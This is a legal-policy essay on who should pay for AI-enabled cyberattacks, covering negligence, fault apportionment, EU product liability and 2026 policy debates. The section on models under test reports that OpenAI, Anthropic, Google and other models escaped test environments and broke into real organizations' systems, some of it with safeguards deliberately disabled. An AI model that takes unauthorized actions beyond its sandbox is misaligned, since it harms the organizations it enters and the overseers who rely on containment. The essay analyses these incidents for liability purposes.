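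Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme gives small organizations a short list of controls in five technical areas and a way to prove that they have them. At the basic level, the organization assesses itself and an outside body checks its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. IASME's *Changes to Cyber Essentials for April 2026* explains that organizations now automatically fail if they don't use multi-factor login or install security updates on time. TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under Cyber Essentials’ new rules* adds that they can no longer leave cloud services that hold their data out of the assessment. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that ministers recommended the scheme in April as a defence against AI threats, along with a free early-warning service.

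DSIT's evaluation cites 2022 data in which certified organizations made 80 percent fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. By 2024 the NCSC was citing a figure of 92 percent, from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. As with insurers' other comparisons, the certificate may not have caused the difference, since certified organizations told DSIT's researchers that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99 percent of internet-based vulnerabilities, but that is weak evidence of protection against AI agents that keep searching for the remaining 1 percent.

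The scheme could still be worth its cost if most of its apparent effect were not real. If only a fifth of the 80 percent effect were real, certification would lower the 40-person clinic's yearly chance of a breach from 10 percent to 8.4 percent, which is worth $48,000. The scheme's larger problem is that few organizations join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counted just over 31,000 certified organizations in early 2024, out of more than five million that were eligible. More firms seem to join because of contracts than because of advice, since 35 percent of the users in DSIT's survey said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it.

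### The federal clearinghouse

The US government has tried to take over some of the work of sorting newly found flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for flaws, confirm which are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. The order also told CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including advanced AI models "where appropriate".

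The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It removes duplicates from AI-generated reports and checks the rest before CISA passes them to software makers. Participation is voluntary. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) warned in September that a 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who thinks that, without clearer protection, companies may hesitate to report unfixed flaws.

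The system for reporting vulnerabilities is still changing. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA accepts reports only through a new platform, VINCE-NT, after November 17. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises about the clearinghouse overblown but thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

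The clinic benefits mostly indirectly. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse may report a flaw to the maker of the clinic's login program sooner, but nobody from the government will install the patch. If the clearinghouse works well, the clinic will receive more patches. A court shouldn't expect more of small clinics on account of the clearinghouse until it gives them something they can use.

### Three rules for a 40-person clinic

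A court or legislature could hold the clinic to the same duty as a hospital chain, which would require the clinic's own staff to install patches within three days and watch the network at night. It could instead set a scaled duty that requires automatic updates, multi-factor login and patches within 14 days. Or it could require the clinic to buy a managed service. The table uses invented costs and assumes that the clinic complies. With no precautions, the clinic has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year and an expected annual loss of $300,000.

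| Rule | Yearly cost | Chance of a breach | Cost plus expected loss | Who bears the patients' $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duty as a hospital chain | $600,000 | 2% | $660,000 | Patients if the clinic complied, otherwise the clinic |
| Scaled duty | $40,000 | 6% | $220,000 | Patients |
| Managed service | $90,000 | 3% | $180,000 | Patients, or the provider if it was careless |

The clinic would not comply with the first rule, because it would do better to take cheaper precautions and pay for any breach. The rule would therefore work much like liability without fault. But patients would be compensated only if they could prove that the missing precautions caused their loss, and only if the clinic could pay. If it had $1 million of liability insurance and few other assets, its patients would bear the other $1 million.

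Under the scaled duty, a clinic that complies owes its patients nothing for a break-in, so they bear expected losses of $120,000 a year, or $6 each. The clinic also has little reason to do more. A managed service would cost it another $50,000 a year but reduce its own losses by only $30,000, even though it would reduce the clinic's and patients' combined losses by $90,000.

Requiring the managed service has the lowest total cost in this example, and it halves the patients' expected loss. It remains better than the scaled duty as long as the service costs less than $130,000 a year. But patients' compensation depends on the provider's ability to pay. If criminals broke into a provider serving a hundred such clinics, the losses could reach $300 million, and $10 million of insurance would cover only a thirtieth of that.

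The rule should therefore specify what the service must achieve, such as patching exposed machines within three days and responding to alarms at night. Otherwise a clinic could satisfy the law by buying the cheapest contract. The clinic should also have to check the provider's certification and insurance, which it can do without IT staff. If it can achieve the same results without the service, the rule should allow that. Where no suitable service is available at a reasonable price, the scaled duty should apply instead, and the clinic should keep fewer records online.

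## Dividing the loss among defender, software maker and AI developer

Criminals will still get into some clinics that patch on time, and even when a clinic is careless, it is often not the only party at fault. In the March breach, the software maker had shipped the flaw, and the criminals used the AI developer's model to turn the published fix into a working attack. A stricter duty on defenders doesn't cancel anyone else's duty, so the developer usually can't defeat the patients' claims by arguing that the clinic should pay because the law now expects clinics to patch within days. But that argument can reduce the developer's share of the damages or defeat a claim that the clinic brings for its own losses.

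### Whether one party's carelessness excuses another's

A superseding cause is a later act that the law treats as the only legal cause of a harm, so anyone who was careless earlier is not liable. An AI developer could argue that either the hacker's crime or the clinic's slow patching was a superseding cause.

The hacker's crime is a weak defense for the AI developer, as it was in the MOVEit case, because any duty to prevent misuse of the model would be meant to prevent such hacks.

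Section 452 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies almost directly to slow patching. Under that section, one person's failure to prevent a harm ordinarily doesn't excuse whoever created the danger, unless the whole responsibility has shifted to the person who failed to act, "because of lapse of time or otherwise". To decide whether it has shifted, courts consider how serious the danger was, what that person knew about it and how likely they were to act.

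Suppose a developer discovers that a customer has used its model to steal a clinic's passwords. The developer closes the account and tells the clinic which passwords to change, but the clinic does nothing for six months. If another criminal then uses those passwords, the developer has a good argument that responsibility had shifted to the clinic. A general rule that clinics must patch within three days doesn't shift responsibility in this way, because it gives the clinic no information about this attacker, and only the developer can close the attacker's account.

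AI developers also have good reason to expect slow patching, since organizations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025. A developer has to allow for careless clinics, as the barge owner in *Carroll Towing* had to allow for careless deckhands. The same rule applies to clinics, which can't excuse an open log-in server by proving that a model's safeguards were weak.

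### Dividing $10 million

Suppose the patients lose $10 million, and a jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the clinic, 30 percent on the software maker and 20 percent on the AI developer. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full $10 million from any of the three. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the difference from the others, in what is called a contribution claim. If the clinic paid everything, it could recover $3 million from the maker and $2 million from the developer.

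The choice between the rules matters when one party can't or won't pay. For example, the developer of an open-weight model may be an overseas company that ignores American courts.

| Situation | Clinic pays | Software maker pays | AI developer pays | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays, under either rule | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Developer out of reach, several | $5 million | $3 million | $0 | $8 million |
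| Developer out of reach, joint and several | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Developer out of reach and clinic has only $1 million, several | $1 million | $3 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Developer out of reach and clinic has only $1 million, joint and several | $1 million | $9 million | $0 | $10 million |

The third row assumes that the court divides the missing $2 million among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Opponents of joint liability would point to the last row, where a software maker with 30 percent of the fault pays 90 percent of the loss, while supporters would point to the row above it, where blameless patients do not recover $6 million.

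Most states have moved away from full joint liability, and many now keep it only for a defendant who bears most of the fault. Texas generally applies it to a defendant with more than 50 percent of the fault, and Pennsylvania to one with at least 60 percent, so none of these three defendants would owe more than its share in either state. Massachusetts still has joint liability but divides contribution equally instead of by fault. Each defendant there would end up paying a third of the loss, so the AI developer would pay $3.33 million instead of $2 million.

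Some states let the jury assign part of the fault to the hackers as well. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury put 75 percent of the blame for an attack outside a bar on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the injured customer. The appeals court held that the bar owed only its own share of the damages for harm such as pain. If a jury put 60 percent on the hackers and divided the rest among the three companies in the same proportions as before, the companies would owe 20, 12 and 8 percent. Under several liability, the patients would receive $4 million.

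The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends that a defendant who failed to protect someone from a particular crime also be liable for the criminal's share of the damages. That is the better rule for hacking cases, because a defendant who failed to guard against hackers shouldn't owe less when the hacker can't be found.

In states that count the fault of absent parties, each percentage point of fault a jury assigns to an unreachable developer costs the patients $100,000 under several liability. The clinic and the software maker therefore gain by exaggerating the model's role. A judge should ask for evidence of what the model did, such as the attacker's own records, before letting a jury assign its developer a share. Even good records may implicate more than one company, since the Cairn operator appeared to combine a commercial coding agent with open-weight models. If two developers had 10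 percent each and only one could pay, the patients would receive $9 million under several liability.

### What the clinic can claim for itself

The clinic has losses of its own, such as investigators' fees and canceled appointments. Under a rule called comparative fault, its own carelessness can reduce or eliminate what it recovers for them. Suppose these losses come to $2 million, and the clinic sues the software maker and the AI developer. If the clinic was 45 percent at fault, it can recover at most $1.1 million. If it was 55 percent at fault, it gets nothing in most states, because they bar recovery by a plaintiff who bears more than half of the blame. Georgia and some other states also bar recovery at exactly half, and a few places, including Maryland and Virginia, generally bar it for a plaintiff with any fault.

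Stricter duties on defenders help AI developers most on the clinic's own claim. If CISA's three-day schedule leads a jury to raise the clinic's share from 45 to 55 percent, the software maker and AI developer together save $1.1 million on that claim. The same change saves them only $1 million on the patients' $10 million claim, and under joint liability they may save nothing if the clinic can't pay.

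The economic loss rule may block the clinic's claim before a court compares fault. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company for the customers they lost when a leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. California's Supreme Court rejected the claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. A clinic that lost only money and has no contract with the AI developer faces the same objection. Its contract with the software maker probably caps what the maker owes.

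InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, doesn't allow civil suits over negligent design of software or hardware. That limit applies only to suits under the statute itself, so a developer can't use it as a defense against negligence claims under state law.

Contribution lets the clinic partly avoid the economic loss rule. If the clinic has paid the patients more than its share, it can generally recover the excess from the developer, because it is enforcing a debt that both owed the patients. But a developer that isn't liable to the patients usually owes no contribution, so if Congress exempted AI developers from patients' claims, the clinic would probably lose its contribution claim too.

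### When a criminal misuses a model

A patient who sues an AI developer for negligence over a criminal's attack has to prove duty, breach and causation. The developer's best argument on duty is that courts rarely hold one person responsible for another's crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the terrorist group use their sites as other users did. Those plaintiffs had to show that the companies knowingly gave substantial help, which is much harder than proving negligence, so the decision helps a developer only by analogy.

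*Who Pays?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the question unsettled and notes that Anthropic faced no repercussions after spies used Claude in a successful hacking campaign in 2025. It compares AI developers with gun makers, who are generally immune from liability for shootings unless they knowingly break the rules on gun sales. It concludes that liability for AI misuse is harder to justify if nobody regulates who may have the models. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because gun makers owe their immunity to a statute Congress passed in 2005, and AI developers have no such statute. Rules on who may have the models would make a breach easier to prove, but negligence can be proved without them.

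*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, concludes that developers face considerable exposure under existing law, especially if they release models without the industry's leading safety practices. It also stresses that how courts will apply the old doctrines is uncertain. The emphasis on safety practices suggests that a patient suing a developer should look for lapses in them. Showing that a model can write an exploit proves little, because a model that helps defenders needs the same skill. A better case would start from something like the 1,000 recovered sessions in which one attacker used commercial agents to break into companies. The patient could then argue that a reasonable developer would have noticed the attacks and closed the account after the first ten sessions.

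Causation may be harder to prove. If the attacker could have done the same job that week with a free model, closing the account would have changed nothing. A court should treat this defense from a developer as it would treat a clinic's claim that the intruder would have found another way in, and ask for evidence about this attacker. If the attacker had already failed with a weaker model, that would show that the stronger one mattered.

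In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and releasing advanced AI should count as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is an adequate way to judge harm from AI agents that act outside their instructions, if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders.

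Strict liability fits data theft badly. The *Restatement (Third)* reserves it for activities with a highly significant risk of *physical* harm, which would cover a sabotaged infusion pump but not copied records. The risk must also remain high even when "all actors", including the clinics, take reasonable care. If careful defenders could prevent nearly all the attacks, as Britain's NCSC said of the ones it saw in autumn 2026, the activity would fail that test. Under this one theory, an AI developer's liability depends partly on what the law can reasonably expect of defenders.

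### When a model under test breaks in by itself

Several intrusions in 2026 involved no criminal and happened when an AI developer or its testing partner asked a model to attack a practice target and the model got into a real organization's systems.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

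The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, dating back to April, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions.

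According to Uren's *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where a Claude model took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access.

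Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes legal responsibility for attacks by rogue AI as untested. No court seems to have ruled on such an attack, but ordinary legal reasoning covers much of the question. A company that tests a driverless car has to keep it on the test track, and nobody would excuse a crash on a public road because the car steered itself there. A model has no assets and can't bear a share of the fault, so a court would divide it among the developer, the testing partner and the organization the model broke into.

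The developer has no criminal to blame, and duty is easier to establish because the developer started the dangerous activity. Breach may also be easier to prove, because Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The safeguards on its public models would also have blocked the attacks, but Anthropic had deliberately turned them off to measure what the models could do. It argues that this is safe only if the test environment keeps the model in. A negligence case would therefore depend on whether Anthropic took enough care to contain the model.

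Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement is about engineering and doesn't settle how a court would divide the fault between Anthropic and Irregular. In the British institute's test, a larger share of the fault might fall on the tester, who had chosen to connect the model to the internet.

The hacked organizations may also share some of the fault, since the weaknesses in Anthropic's three incidents were basic. If a company spent $400,000 responding to such an intrusion and a jury found it 25 percent at fault for poor security, it would recover $300,000, provided the economic loss rule let it recover anything. A claim under the federal hacking statute could fail over what the developer knew. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it isn't enough to hack a website,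 "it's that you knowingly hack a website". A developer that didn't know its model had left the test didn't knowingly hack anyone. So a company could clearly prove that a developer was careless and still struggle to recover its costs. If the model had taken its customers' data, those customers would be in much the same position as the clinic's patients.

None of the hacked organizations appears to have sued for damages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue instead asked for the details of the hack to be made public and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defenses. Meeting such a request can help other defenders more than a private settlement would, but it doesn't establish what the developer owed.

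In Lake's article on the October attacks, a security expert argues that companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks, and calls the idea of AI as an autonomous being "insane". The law doesn't treat AI as an autonomous being either, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company knew about the hacking. Criminal charges would make more sense against a company that learned its model was inside somebody's network and let the test continue.

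Developers will find it harder to claim that the next incident was a surprise. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A developer sued over a test in April 2026 could still contest that, but one whose model escaped in November would have had four months of warnings from its competitors.

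A German decision from June 2026 suggests how a court might treat a developer that argues its victims should have protected themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users can check for themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The case concerned false statements rather than hacking, and it does not bind American courts. Its reasoning applies better to a model that the developer is testing for its own purposes than to one that a criminal is using.

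### What software makers owe in the United States and Europe

American law places few duties on software makers. CSIS finds no firm precedent for making them pay when a hacked organization had taken reasonable care, and notes that SolarWinds was not held liable after spies spread an attack through its software in 2020. But courts have so far allowed the negligence claim against Progress over its MOVEit software to proceed.

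The Cyber Resilience Act (2024), one of two new European Union laws on the subject, sets security duties for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027. A maker must not ship a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, must make its default settings secure, and must fix flaws through generally free updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who publish software outside any business are exempt, and the foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

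The reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, and cover older products too. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users, which could give a clinic notice before the flaw reaches CISA's catalog. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published an open letter asking companies to make cyber defense a leadership priority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence*, observes that the EU had already mandated the reporting the letter requested.

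The Act leaves enforcement to regulators and doesn't give a hacked clinic a claim for damages. Compensation comes under the other law, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. A product that breaks mandatory safety rules, such as those in the Cyber Resilience Act, can be presumed defective. Like the Act, the directive exempts free software supplied outside a business.

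Suppose a European hospital buys an infusion pump in 2027. Criminals exploit a flaw in its software, and the pump gives a patient an overdose.

The criminals' role in the attack doesn't reduce what the software maker owes the patient. The directive's preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

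The effect of a missed update on liability depends on whether the maker, the hospital or the patient was responsible for it. A maker that never issued a necessary security update can't escape liability by arguing that the danger arose after the sale. If the maker issued the update and the hospital didn't install it, the maker isn't liable for the lack of an update. The patient could still argue that the pump was defective from the start, because it already had the flaw when the hospital bought it. The hospital's delay wouldn't then reduce the patient's claim against the maker, since only the injured person's own fault can reduce it. A patient who ignored update notices on a glucose monitor at home could recover less.

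The directive does not cover business losses, so the hospital cannot use it to recover the cost of its investigators or canceled operations. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive also excludes property used only for work and data used for work.

Patients whose records are stolen usually get nothing from the software maker either. The EU's new product liability directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but thieves who copy a file do neither, and under the directive's preamble a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself for a claim. The patients would have to sue the clinic under the GDPR. The directive therefore leaves the loss from the most common kind of breach with the defender, even if the flaw was the software maker's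 fault.

For injuries, cheap AI scanning makes the directive stricter over time. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, unless the country has removed that defense. A maker could once have used this defense for a subtle flaw that had gone unnoticed for ten years, but the defense is much weaker when a model that anyone can pay for finds such flaws in an afternoon.

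The directive fits AI misuse poorly. An AI system that injures someone by making a mistake can be defective, but it is doubtful whether a model that did what a criminal asked is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove against AI companies but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses that want an AI developer to pay for a hack have to rely on each country's ordinary liability rules.

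### Who should pay, according to the 2026 disputants

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that AI developers should not get liability exemptions. Uren quotes him as saying that the best way to guarantee safety is for the technology's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". The best argument for this position is that developers know more than any regulator about what their models can do, and a company that expects to pay for accidents will look for precautions that nobody has thought to require. Uren adds that the recent incidents look like foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

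Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on September 30 a bipartisan group of senators went further and called for both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to fight attacks by rogue AI agents. Including users is the most useful part of the proposal, because a company that gives an AI agent its network credentials and too much freedom may be the only party that could have stopped it. Criminal liability is also reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can treat damages as a business expense, while the threat of prison could still deter its managers. But criminal liability normally depends on what a person knew, and developers can't see most misuse until afterwards.

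Bessent says the developers are asking for liability shields or for antitrust waivers that would let them coordinate on safety. An antitrust waiver would let competitors agree, for example, to delay a dangerous release or share the names of customers they had banned, and it need not reduce what victims of a hack can recover. The case for a shield is that one model serves millions of honest users, including defenders who scan their code with it. If a developer had to pay for the harm caused by every criminal user, it might block so much security work that defenders lost more than attackers. CSIS reports that prominent researchers already find the public models nearly useless for their work because of the guardrails.

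Executives discussed the same dispute at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December. According to CFi.CN's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), the head of Kraft Heinz wanted stronger outside oversight and more responsibility for model creators, but was unsure who should ultimately pay for attacks. That uncertainty is defensible because making developers more careful and compensating victims are separate aims. The head of UPS, which holds 70 petabytes of data, said that companies must answer for the data they keep, that AI developers should share responsibility for the cost of security, and that the right solution depends on the case. UPS once had perhaps seven days to repair a flaw, which its chief said is no longer nearly enough.

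Google's infrastructure chief stressed that AI also helps defenders, by finding and fixing flaws faster and by proving mathematically that software is safe. InternetUA reports that Google's representative also compared AI developers to computer makers, whom nobody sues when a criminal uses a laptop. The comparison works fairly well for an open-weight model, because its developer no longer controls it after release. It works badly for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives every request and can refuse it, while a laptop maker can't see what its customers type.

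### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In hacking cases, who that is depends on the kind of attack.

When a flaw has a patch, the defender is best placed to prevent the loss. Neither the software maker nor the AI developer can install the patch on the clinic's server. In an earlier example, the clinic spent $2,000 to install one urgent patch early.

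The software maker can often prevent losses from an unknown flaw at the lowest cost. The scan and repairs priced earlier came to about $30,300, or about $30 per customer if the program has 1,000 customers. A $4,000 gateway for every customer would cost $4 million. The gateways may still be worth buying because they would also protect against other flaws, but the maker should fix its own code first.

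When a model is under test, the developer and its testing partner are plainly best placed to prevent harm. They can check whether the test machines are connected to the internet before they start, and no outsider knows that the test is taking place. Bessent and the senators have their best case here. None of the arguments for a liability shield applies, because making a developer pay for escaped tests wouldn't block any honest customers.

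Misuse of a hosted model is the hardest case to decide. Closing one account might have stopped a campaign against 1,200 sites, each of which otherwise had to defend itself. But the benefit depends on whether attackers switch to another model. Suppose stricter monitoring costs a developer $1 million a year, including the legitimate work it blocks, and targets campaigns that cause $10 million in harm. It would be well worth requiring if every attacker gave up. If attackers switched and still caused more than 90 percent of the harm, it would prevent less than $1 million and would not be worth its cost.

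As free models improve, the case for monitoring hosted ones therefore weakens, but a clinic's patch works the same whichever model the attacker uses. This is the strongest reason for future rules to concentrate on defenders, though it doesn't excuse a developer whose carelessness made a difference in a particular attack.

The developer of an open-weight model can't close an attacker's account. Its only easy opportunity to prevent misuse comes before release, when it can test the model's hacking skill and decide whether to publish the weights. A court could ask whether that decision was reasonable given what other models could already do. Excusing developers because they can no longer control their models would reward them for giving up control.

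Looking only for the party that can prevent harm most cheaply can mislead, because precautions often work best together. Suppose better monitoring by AI developers halved the number of attacks in the clinic's patching example. Faster patching would then lower the clinic's yearly chance of a breach from 5 to 1.5 percent, instead of from 10 to 3. That would prevent $175,000 a year in expected losses, still more than the $150,000 that faster patching costs. For 1,000 such clinics that already patch quickly, the monitoring would prevent $75 million a year in expected losses. Both precautions are worth requiring, so a court that excused either party because of the other's duty would give up the benefit of one of them.

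UPS's position comes closest to this result. A complete shield for AI developers is the worst option, because it removes a reason for them to take precautions that only they can take, without reducing the loss. In the $10 million example, the patients would bear the developer's $2 million if the jury still counted the developer's fault under several liability. Otherwise the clinic would pay $1.25 million of it and the software maker $750,000.
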